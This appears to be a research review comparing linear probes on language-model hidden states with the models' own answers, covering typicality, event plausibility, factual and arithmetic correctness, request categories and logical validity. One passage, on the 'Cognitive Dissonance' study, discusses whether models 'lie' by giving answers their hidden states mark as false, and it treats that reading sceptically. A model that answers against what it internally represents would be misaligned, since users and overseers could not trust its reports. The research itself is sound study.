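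Shani and colleagues seem to have pooled all the categories in each dataset, which may have lowered the correlations further. They begin to mark ρ as statistically significant at about 0.084, which is the threshold for 552 items. Within one category of 55 items, the threshold would be about 0.27. Pooling can hide agreement within categories. Suppose three birds have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with "bird", three pieces of furniture have cosines of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with "furniture", and people rate the items in each trio 3, 2 and 1, with 3 the most typical. The order is perfect within each category, but the pooled ρ is only 0.48 because the furniture cosines are all lower than the bird cosines.

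In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) applied several methods to a single BERT model, so differences between the scores reflect the method. They computed ρ within each category and then averaged across categories. When they averaged a word's hidden states over many sentences and took the cosine with the category name, ρ was 0.298 on Rosch's ratings. The average for "orange" mixes the fruit with the color and the company. They therefore sorted each word's hidden states into clusters, which roughly separate its senses, and used the highest cosine between any cluster for the item and any cluster for the category. This raised ρ to 0.386. They reported the best-performing layer for each method, which biases both figures upward, but the increase suggests that part of the weak first result came from how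 they read typicality from the hidden states.

They also estimated how well people agree with one another by comparing Rosch's American ratings from 1975 with British ratings from 2005 where the two overlapped. The average ρ was 0.66 for young British adults and 0.57 for older ones, so a model that reproduced one group's ratings perfectly would still score only about 0.6 on the other's. By that standard, 0.386 is moderate and Llama-3-70B's 0.16 is still low.

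*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) repeats the two tests by Shani and colleagues but compares words by the sparse features they share. Feature absorption could distort that measure. If "shirt" activates a shirt feature in place of the general clothing feature, it will share fewer features with "clothing" and look less typical of clothing than it should.

Renner and colleagues' results also permit a rough comparison between BERT's hidden states and its output. They ran the "A robin is a bird" test of Misra and colleagues, which uses output probabilities, on the same BERT model. It gave a ρ of 0.396 on Rosch's ratings, almost the same as the 0.386 from hidden states. It would be a mistake to infer that the two methods order the items alike. If two sets of scores correlate with a third at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

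r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

In one category, where the two correlations with people are 0.386 and 0.396, the correlation between hidden states and output could be anywhere from −0.69 to almost 1. Hidden states and output could therefore match people about equally well and still rank the items in largely opposite orders. Even if each correlated with people at 0.9, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.62.

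### Placing items on a scale

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found much stronger correlations in Llama-3-70B, one of the models that did poorly on typicality. They used human ratings of things in nine categories on features such as size, speed and danger, with 52 category-feature pairs in total.

To rate animals by size, they showed the model one example from each end of the scale, a whale and an ant, and then asked it to rate other animals. They took a hidden state for each animal and compared it with the difference between the two extremes:

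score(x) = similarity(h(x), h(whale) − h(ant))

The median correlation (ρ) between these scores and people's ratings was 0.817, and ρ exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairings. The scores beat older word vectors on most pairings, even when the researchers left out items with extreme values. The weakest result was for the age associated with items of clothing.

This method differs from the cosine test in at least three ways. The prompt makes size relevant before the model computes the hidden state, the subtraction picks out one direction, and each correlation covers a single category. Any of these could account for much of the difference between 0.16 and 0.82. People may also agree more about size than about typicality. The median agreement between random halves of the human raters was 0.954, compared with about 0.6 between the typicality norms.

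The result shows that Llama-3-70B's hidden states can carry fine gradations of size or danger, but these are not degrees of category membership. An elephant is larger than a dog but is not more of an animal. A typicality version would ask the model how good an example of a bird each item is and use the difference between a robin and a bat as the scale. This would measure something close to a verbal judgment, because it would read the hidden state while the model was preparing a rating. Xu and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings but not with the model's own ratings.

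They also tested category membership, using vectors that the model computed while working out a word from its definition. They assigned each of 962 objects to whichever of 23 categories had the closest average vector, leaving that object out of the average. The result matched the human label 90.6 percent of the time. However, they had first removed every object that belonged to more than one category, which probably excluded many borderline cases. Definitions also tend to name the category, as in "a garment worn on the hands", so the vector may have contained the category from the start.

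Xu and colleagues add a caution of their own: models may not draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### Predicting how people's votes divide

Typicality and size ratings are indirect evidence about borderline cases, which are easiest to recognize when people disagree about whether something belongs to a category. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used data on such disagreement, although their categories contain events instead of objects. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because a day isn't the sort of thing that could chill a drink.

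They collected matched sentences that differed in category, ran each through a model and recorded the hidden state at the final period. For each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible, they averaged the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ᵢ − r₋ᵢ)

Here r₊ᵢ and r₋ᵢ are the hidden states for the two sentences in the i-th of n matched pairs. The vector v has the same direction as the weights of a mean-difference probe. Lepori and colleagues classified a new pair of sentences by checking which hidden state had the larger dot product with v, without setting a cutoff. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the data to test each candidate layer.

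This stage compared hidden states with expert labels, using sentence probability as the rival method. A sentence describing a probable event should be more probable than one describing an impossible event. Averaged over models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors distinguished every pair of categories on new datasets at least as well as sentence probability did. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability better distinguished probable events from inconceivable ones.

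Some of the new sentences were deliberately misleading. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable but contains related words, whereas "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is only improbable. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on such pairs, but the difference vectors were reliable. Both methods did well when the two sentences used the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

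The difference vectors also appeared in a consistent order as models grew and as training progressed. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable. They separated improbable from impossible last, which is also the distinction that young children find hard.

For the human votes, Lepori and colleagues reduced each sentence to three numbers, its dot products with the vectors for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression to the share of people who chose each category. With only two options, possible and impossible, it has the familiar form

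P(possible) = sigmoid(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + b)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three numbers. The regression trained on the vote shares, not on the majority answers. The researchers predicted each sentence's votes from a regression fitted to all the others. The following examples use hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, and the last column comes from a regression that had only the sentence's probability to go on.

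| Event | People voting "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

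The three sentences about staying awake differ by a single word, and the regression on sentence probability gives them nearly the same score. The difference vectors rank them correctly, with the five-day sentence in the middle. The vectors' mean squared error on the three sentences is 0.02, compared with 0.16 for sentence probability.

On the borderline sentence alone, though, sentence probability was slightly closer to the human vote, at 0.63 against 0.67. A method that predicts about 0.6 for everything will look accurate whenever people are split, so a good prediction for a borderline item means little unless the method also predicts values near 0 or 1 for clear items.

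Lepori and colleagues checked for this by comparing entropies. The entropy of a vote is highest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. For "5 days", the real vote has an entropy of 0.997 bits and the predicted vote 0.91. For "5 years", the real vote has 0.29 and the predicted vote 0.81, so the regression predicted far more disagreement than there was. Across all the sentences, predicted and actual entropies correlated better when the predictions used the difference vectors than when they used sentence probability, the main directions of variation in the hidden states, or random directions. Sentence probability supplied only one number per sentence, but the other two alternatives supplied three, as the difference vectors did, so the advantage does not come merely from having more numbers to fit.

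This study gives the best evidence, among the studies of human norms discussed here, that hidden states reflect borderline status as well as clear membership. Sentences that people disagreed about tended to lie between the groups of sentences they agreed about. But the regression was fitted to human votes, so the model's own cutoff may lie elsewhere.

The disagreement may also differ from disagreement about bandaids, because whether someone can stay awake for five days is a factual question. People have stayed awake for more than ten days, and the 47 percent who voted "impossible" probably didn't know that.

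The study also did not ask the models any questions. A model that assigns nearly the same probability to a sentence with "five days" as to one with "five years" might still answer correctly when asked whether each is possible. Lepori and colleagues did use the vectors to steer the models' output, which provides evidence about whether the models use this information.

### A model's word choices and its own hidden states

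Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared models with themselves. They gave eight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks using the same 5,000 common English nouns. In free association, a model saw one noun and produced five related words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. In the other task, which they call forced choice, a model saw a noun with a list of 16 others and picked the two most related. The model wrote out its choices, unlike in the yes-or-no forced choice scored on answer tokens. Each noun came with 313 lists, which together contained every other noun exactly once.

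The researchers measured how similar two words were in a model's behavior by taking the cosine between their response counts. The cosine would be high if, for example, "shirt" and "jacket" both led the model to pick "button", "closet" and "sleeve". They also computed the cosine between the words' hidden states, then correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs of words. For comparison, they correlated each model's hidden-state similarities with those from older word vectors and from the other seven models.

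| Compared with the model's hidden-state similarities | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarities in the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The averages cover all layers after the static embeddings, all eight models and four ways of prompting for the hidden states. A model's behavior appeared to match its hidden states fairly well or rather poorly, depending on the task.

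Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the data each task produces. Both tasks yield about 600 responses per word. In forced choice, the responses come from a shared set of 5,000 nouns, and the model must compare words it would never produce on its own. In free association, the model can write anything, but it mostly repeats a few strong associates. Two moderately similar words may then share no responses, which gives them a similarity of zero however close their hidden states are. This problem, which resembles the one with scoring free-text answers about bandaids, is a reason to prefer constrained questions when comparing answers with activations.

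The agreement also depended on which hidden states were used. Forced choices correlated at 0.46 with hidden states taken from the task's instructions, but at 0.35 with hidden states averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. The match was best about 30 percent of the way through the layers for prompts that focused on the word, and about 72 percent of the way through for ordinary sentences. A researcher who tried only one layer and one prompt could underestimate the agreement.

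Even the forced-choice result is modest when examined word by word. Of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the hidden states, only about one was also among the five closest in behavior. Much of the 0.43 may also reflect knowledge that all the models share. The researchers used the other models' hidden states, FastText and BERT to predict a model's hidden-state similarities for held-out words. These explained 56.9 percent of the variance, and adding the model's own behavior in both tasks raised that to 58.7 percent, a small but real gain. On this evidence, a model's word choices reveal little about what sets it apart from other models, such as an unusual boundary for clothing.

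Similarity also differs from membership. A leash is closely associated with a dog but is not a kind of dog. A button is closer to most garments than a snorkel is to most sports equipment, yet a snorkel counts as sports equipment and a button does not count as a garment. Even if a model's word choices matched its hidden states perfectly in placing "bandaid" nearer to "sock" than to "lamp", we still wouldn't know whether the model would call a bandaid clothing.

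## Probes and answers compared on the same items

Judgments on individual items can show where a model draws a category's boundary, which word similarities cannot do. Several studies give a probe and the model the same questions and score both on each question. Most use questions with correct answers, so they measure how often each method matches expert labels. Only some also report how often the two methods agree with each other.

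### Confident and uncertain disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made an early comparison with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now long outdated. They used three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions based on search queries, and CREAK contains true and false claims. SciQ contains science exam questions, which they cut down to the right option and one wrong one.

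The paper determines the model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two options. The probe is a logistic regression trained to tell correct question-answer pairs from incorrect ones, using the last layer's final hidden state for each pair. In the paper's example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 0.1. The paper also tests a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions.

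| Questions | Model | Answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate every time. Some researchers had taken results like these as a sign that models "lie", giving answers that they internally represent as false. To test this, Liu and colleagues divided each method's probability for the correct answer into thirds, which gives nine combinations.

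| | Answer confidently wrong | Answer uncertain | Answer confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

They kept "deception" in quotation marks because they did not attribute intention to the models. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

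Any two imperfectly correlated scores will disagree mostly near their cutoffs, so this pattern can arise without the model holding a second, hidden judgment. The classes also exaggerate the disagreement. If the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the model gives it 0.6, both choose correctly, but the pair counts as heterogeneity.

Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. A well-calibrated method is right, for example, 70 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 percent. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three sets, but its answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. On CREAK, its answers were close to guessing. The study does not report an AUC for the answer margins, which would help show whether a threshold offset was the cause. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts probably existed,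 especially for CREAK.

Combining the methods produced only small gains, but these show that the answers contained information the probe missed. Liu and colleagues infer that the models encode some of this information nonlinearly. The probe may also have missed information because it reads a hidden state computed after the answer appears, while the model computes its answer probabilities from an earlier one.

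### Facts and sums in newer models

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The models answered questions freely, and linear probes estimated whether each answer was correct. To get a verbal judgment, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability of "True", a measure called P(True).

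The table gives AUCs for the instruction-tuned versions, which developers train to follow requests. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Winobias contains questions about which person a pronoun refers to. The P(True) column shows the better of two variants.

| Model and test | P(True) | Probe at the last token | Probe at the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
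| Mistral, Winobias | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, math | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, math | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford", the answer itself. On TriviaQA, probing only the last token of Mistral's reply would have made the probe look slightly worse than the model's verbal judgment.

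Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On TriviaQA, the probe's choices for instruction-tuned Mistral were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the model's most frequent answer and 63 percent for its default answer. For the version without instruction tuning, the probe's choices were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the most frequent answer.

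The probe improved accuracy most on questions that the model answered inconsistently. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, Mistral answered Q 15 times and X 15 times. On questions where Mistral's answers were split about evenly between right and wrong, the probe chose the correct answer 78 percent of the time, while the most frequent answer was correct 50 percent of the time. For Llama, the figures were 60 and 46 percent. The model's answers to these questions resemble its answers to borderline cases, but these questions have correct answers (Q, in the example), while the question of how to categorize bookends may not.

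The breakdown by type of question can make the probe look better than it is. Orgad and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the model answered correctly. On questions it usually got wrong, the most frequent answer scored zero by definition, so the probe could only improve on it. On questions it usually got right, the probe scored 89 percent and the most frequent answer scored 99. The probe's overall gain of four points is a fairer summary.

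Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked how well each method ranks many possible answers to one question. They measured this as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one, and a tie counts as a failure. They collected about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models. A separate model marked the answers. The researchers then scored every answer with a linear probe and with three measures based on the model's output probabilities, including P(True).

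The probe ranked answers better than every output measure for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output measure. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. The best output measure was always P(True), which is obtained by asking the model to check an answer, so this kind of prompt can recover part of what a model fails to produce unprompted.

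One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Proposed maker | Correct? | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

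The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1, while P(True)'s is 5/8. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the probe rejects all six answers and P(True) accepts four. Each classifies four of the six correctly, and they disagree on four. K, like AUC, does not depend on the cutoff, so a method with a higher K does not necessarily separate right from wrong answers better at a given cutoff.

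For 7.2 percent of the questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, but the probe ranked the right answers above every wrong one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, partly because the sample often contained no right answer.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probed the same hidden states for a model's answer and for the correct one. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471, balancing the data between those it got right and those it got wrong. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. Both exceeded 90 percent accuracy in the late layers. Because there were ten possible digits, a probe for the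 correct digit could not succeed just by reversing the model's answer.

The probes do not seem to have learned to add the two numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to recover the digits of both numbers, and these were 88 to 100 percent accurate, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. They conclude that the late hidden states probably contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines. If so, the probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong because the model never finished computing the correct sum.

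### Eight categories of request

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes and answers on category membership. Their categories are kinds of request that a user might make of an AI assistant, defined by three distinctions:

- **Source:** The information is either available, in the request or as a stable fact, or must come from an external source.
- **Transformation:** The request needs either simple retrieval or some further processing, such as arithmetic, counting or comparison.
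- **World effect:** The user asks either for information or for a change, such as a booking or a payment.

Combining the three yes-or-no distinctions gives eight classes. Answering "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" uses available information, requires only retrieval and changes nothing. Finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest one first requires information that isn't yet available, involves more than retrieval and changes something.

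The researchers stipulated these boundaries. Cristiano Ronaldo's current club counts as external information even if the model has memorized the answer, because players change clubs. Setting an alarm for 17:15 counts as using available information because the request supplies every detail. Under the Literal Verb Rule, "find a hotel" is a request for information even if the user obviously means to book one.

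Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 requests, 200 per class. Half came from a collection based largely on existing benchmarks. GPT-5 mini wrote the other half, producing eight requests for each scenario, one per class, so that the topic would not reveal the class. They trained a separate probe for each distinction, using the layer that did best on 160 validation requests. The 920 test requests included 400 from five subject areas excluded from the scenario-based training data.

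The probes read the hidden state at the end of each request, before the model replied. To get the verbal judgments, the researchers used a prompt that defined the three distinctions, gave four labeled examples, and told the model to output the three labels without explanation. A response counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

| Model | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 68.04% |
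| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 59.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 69.46% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 54.35% |

For Llama, the paper also scores each distinction separately.

| Distinction | Probe | Model's answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3% | 78.8% | 18.5 |
| Transformation | 97.3% | 88.8% | 8.5 |
| World effect | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.2 |

The gap averages 9.4 points per distinction but widens to 26 points when all three labels must be correct. If errors on the three distinctions were independent, the model would get all three labels right about 69 percent of the time (0.788 × 0.888 × 0.980), close to the actual 68 percent.

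On 29.6 percent of the requests, Llama's probe got all three labels right and its answer did not. The reverse happened on 3.6 percent. Combined with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that both were right on 64.4 percent and both wrong on 2.4 percent. Even if they made the same mistake every time both were wrong, they gave identical labels on at most 66.8 percent of the requests, a low rate for items that the researchers had selected for being clear.

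### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

The probes learned the researchers' boundaries from 1,600 labeled requests, while the prompt contained only four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the gap they found between probes and answers applies to these test conditions, not to what the models could express under other prompts.

Their baselines show how much labels alone can contribute. They trained three classifiers on the same 1,600 requests without using the four models' hidden states. The best classifier used only words and fragments of words, and it scored 85.98 percent, at least 16 points above any model's answers. For Llama, the probe beat the answers by 26 points, and this classifier beat them by 18. Because the classifier had no access to Llama, its lead cannot reveal what Llama represents. A probe's lead over the model's answers on this test is therefore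 weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

The hidden states did help on requests with misleading wording. Choo and colleagues also tested the classifiers and probes on 220 such requests, which GPT-5 generated and Claude Sonnet 5 screened. One request gives a figure from a report titled "Current Stock" and asks only for that figure. The three baseline classifiers got 36 to 39 percent of the requests entirely right, and the probes got 58 to 62 percent. However, the paper gives no scores for the models' own answers to these requests, so it is unknown whether they would have done better or worse than the probes.

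The definitions in the prompt also include about twenty short examples, each labeled on one distinction, and state the Literal Verb Rule in full. Llama, the only model with separate scores for each distinction, made few errors on the distinction this rule governs. So a stipulated boundary does not by itself produce a large gap, at least when the rule is easy to apply. Llama's low error rate is only modest evidence that the rule helped, because verbs such as "book" and "show" usually point to the right label anyway.

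The rules for source are harder to apply, and the four complete examples illustrate them poorly. Three are labeled "external", and the fourth, labeled "available", is a request to set an alarm, so none shows a question that the model can answer without looking anything up. This may have made the models choose "external" too often, which would resemble a threshold offset. The paper does not report the direction of the errors or the answer margins, which are an important baseline in later controlled experiments.

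Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently had little trouble with the definitions. It reviewed the 1,680 scenario-based requests for correct labels, naturalness and ambiguity, and accepted 97 percent on its first pass. GPT-5 mini had written those requests to fit the labels, which made them easier to accept. Still, the result suggests that the gap comes partly from the limited ability of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to apply a long set of instructions, not only from missing information about the boundary.

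The probe and the answer also came from different prompts. The probe read a hidden state from the request alone, just before the model responded, and that state could reflect whether the model was about to calculate something or look for missing information. The classification prompt required the model to connect the request to the researchers' definitions and produce letter codes. A probe fitted to the hidden state at the end of the classification prompt would show whether the information was still linearly readable when the model chose its labels.

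The objection about labels applies less to the study by Gekhman and colleagues. They also trained their probe on labeled examples from 2,000 questions, but removed overlaps between training and test questions. A probe cannot learn who made the Volvo B58 from an example about another vehicle, so that information had to come from the model. The probe could still learn from the labels how the model's hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas P(True) had to distinguish them without training. In the study by Choo and colleagues, by contrast, the probe learns the position of the boundary itself from the labels.

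### Do more examples or reasoning close the gap?

The fairest test trains both methods on the same labels. Liu and colleagues came close by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL (continuing its training) on correct question-and-answer pairs, then comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with a probe on the original model. The probe was 1.7 percent more accurate on BoolQ, but the answers were 6.9 percent more accurate on SciQ and 4.0 percent more accurate on CREAK. Fine-tuning therefore reversed the probe's advantage on those last two datasets. The original model might not have been able to give those answers, since fine-tuning changes the model. But the comparison shows that if a trained probe beats the answers of a model that wasn't fine-tuned, that is poor evidence that the answers are inherently worse.

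Adding examples to the prompt leaves the model unchanged, but it may not make the model's answers use context as well as a classifier trained on its hidden states. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested how well models predict the emphasis on 89,935 spoken words, compared with a baseline that gave each word its usual label regardless of context. With 500 examples in its prompt, Qwen3.8 27B was right 39.5 percent of the time when its answer differed from the baseline, while the baseline was right on 39.8 percent of those words. A classifier trained on the same model's hidden states was right 51.4 percent of the time when it differed from the baseline, while the baseline was right on 30.8 percent of those words.

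The emphasis study also found signs that the probe had learned a bias in the labels. Speakers tend to lengthen the last word of a phrase, and this lengthening is partly counted as emphasis in the labels. The probe's advantage over prompting was 7.9 points on the last word of an utterance and 4.2 points on words inside the sentence. But final words and words before punctuation accounted for only 23 percent of the total advantage, so this bias cannot explain most of it.

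Examples in a prompt can convey a boundary only if the model can identify which side each one is on. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, tested a Mistral model on prompts containing 32 examples, with and without labels. The model did worse with unlabeled examples than with no examples. A longer prompt is therefore not automatically a fairer test of the model, and a category study should check that its examples cover both sides of each boundary.

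A model's answers may poorly reflect the category information in its hidden states, even when the prompt includes labeled examples. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) tested six models on ten classification datasets. Its method assigned each item to the class with the nearest average last-layer hidden state, and beat methods based on the probabilities of the label words by about 20 to 50 percent. The prompt examples helped the hidden states form separable groups, but the label-word probabilities did not separate those groups well. The method needed extra items to calculate the averages, so it too used more information than the answers did.

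There is less evidence on reasoning. Choo and colleagues prohibited explanations and turned off Qwen's optional thinking mode, so their results do not show whether reasoning would have helped. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested reasoning on a related task, in which a model must decide whether it needs an external tool. A linear probe balanced accuracy and efficiency better than prompting the model directly or having it reason before acting. Reasoning's worse balance may reflect the extra computation it takes rather than less accurate decisions.

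A cleaner experiment would train the probe on, say, 8, 32 and 500 labeled requests, put the same labeled requests in the model's prompt, and compare the two accuracies at each size. If the accuracies matched, the gap that Choo and colleagues found would be mostly due to the difference in the number of labels. If the probe was more accurate at every size, the model would be using the same examples less effectively than the probe.

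### The missing borderline items

None of these studies reports how often probes and answers agree on items whose category people dispute, and two of them deliberately removed such items. Gekhman and colleagues left out questions about where something is located, because a city, a state and a country could all be correct, and questions about who owns something, because the owner could be a person or a corporation. These exclusions make the scoring reliable, but they remove cases in which a probe and an answer might reasonably reflect different interpretations.

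Choo and colleagues told Gemini to reject any benchmark-based request that was "ambiguous, borderline, or mislabelled", including any that it could not label with at least 85 percent confidence. They flagged these requests for inspection before finalizing the data. The misleading requests they added later are difficult but not borderline, because each has a definite label under the rules. If they had kept the rejected requests, they could have compared the probe's classification of each one with the model's answer, without choosing a correct label.

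The closest available substitute measures distance from a boundary. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) plots the accuracy of probes and of stated comparisons for pairs of numbers a and b against log₂(a/b), which approaches zero as the numbers become equal. One number in each pair is definitely larger, so even the closest pairs are hard cases, not borderline ones. A category study could use the same kind of plot, with human votes in place of the ratio, to show how often the probe and the answer agree as the vote approaches an even split.

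## Controlled experiments: a logical verdict and a number line

Villuri and colleagues tested a model on 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They measured answer margins as well as the model's answers and a probe's scores, to separate a poor ranking from a misplaced cutoff. Cacioli tested a different sharp boundary, between one-digit and two-digit numbers, and found that the hidden states of six models reflected it, but concluded that only two of the models could identify it when asked. The logic experiment gives reasons to doubt that conclusion, and the number experiment points to a weakness in the logic experiment.

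### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri and colleagues used 30 patterns of logical argument, each 8 to 16 steps long, in versions on 20 topics, for a total of 600 arguments. The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit. In 527 of the false conclusions, the edit reversed a statement, for example by adding or removing "not". The other edits swapped names or phrases. In one true conclusion, an application builds successfully and a testing system marks a module as tested. The false version swaps "application" and "module", so it contains exactly the same words.

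Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also accepted 503 more false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options did not change the results.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to separate valid from invalid conclusions. Because each argument pattern occurred in 20 versions, a probe trained on a pattern might simply learn which conclusion belonged to it. They therefore trained on 29 patterns, tested on the thirtieth, and repeated this until every pattern had been tested. They also chose the probe's layer using only the training patterns. The probe's AUC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every pattern. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, it classified 89.8 percent of the conclusions correctly.

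The answer margins had an AUC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so if the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would be negative. In the terms introduced earlier, this pattern is mostly miscalibration.

### Correcting the cutoff

If the cutoff is the problem, subtracting one number from every margin should fix most of it. Villuri and colleagues chose the number using 29 of the 30 patterns, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The best value was about 2.9 logits, and subtracting it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

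No other cutoff could have done much better. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best accuracy on a balanced set of items is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. An AUC of 0.887 gives 80 percent and the probe's 0.964 gives 90 percent, both within a point of what the researchers measured. The model's answers were 40 points less accurate than the probe. About 31 of those points came from the cutoff and only 9 from a poorer ranking.

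| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Forced choice with corrected cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The larger Qwen3 models already had their cutoffs in about the right place, so the correction hardly changed their forced choices. The 8B model's free-form answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, mainly because 113 of the 8B answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". Of the remaining 8B answers, 93.7 percent were right.

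The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01 in the larger models. In the 4B model, the direction that determines the margin separated the two groups as well as the probe's direction did. Yet the margin direction's cosine with the difference between the groups' average hidden states was at most 0.26. This again shows that an ordinary cosine is weak evidence about whether two scores sort items alike.

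The correction needs some outside information. Villuri and colleagues obtained the same 81 percent without labels by moving the cutoff to the median margin, but this works only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. Nobody knows what share of a list of borderline garments should count as clothing. Villuri and colleagues also tried estimating the offset from prompts that replaced the real content with meaningless placeholders, but this raised accuracy only to 55.9 percent, and the estimate shifted by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

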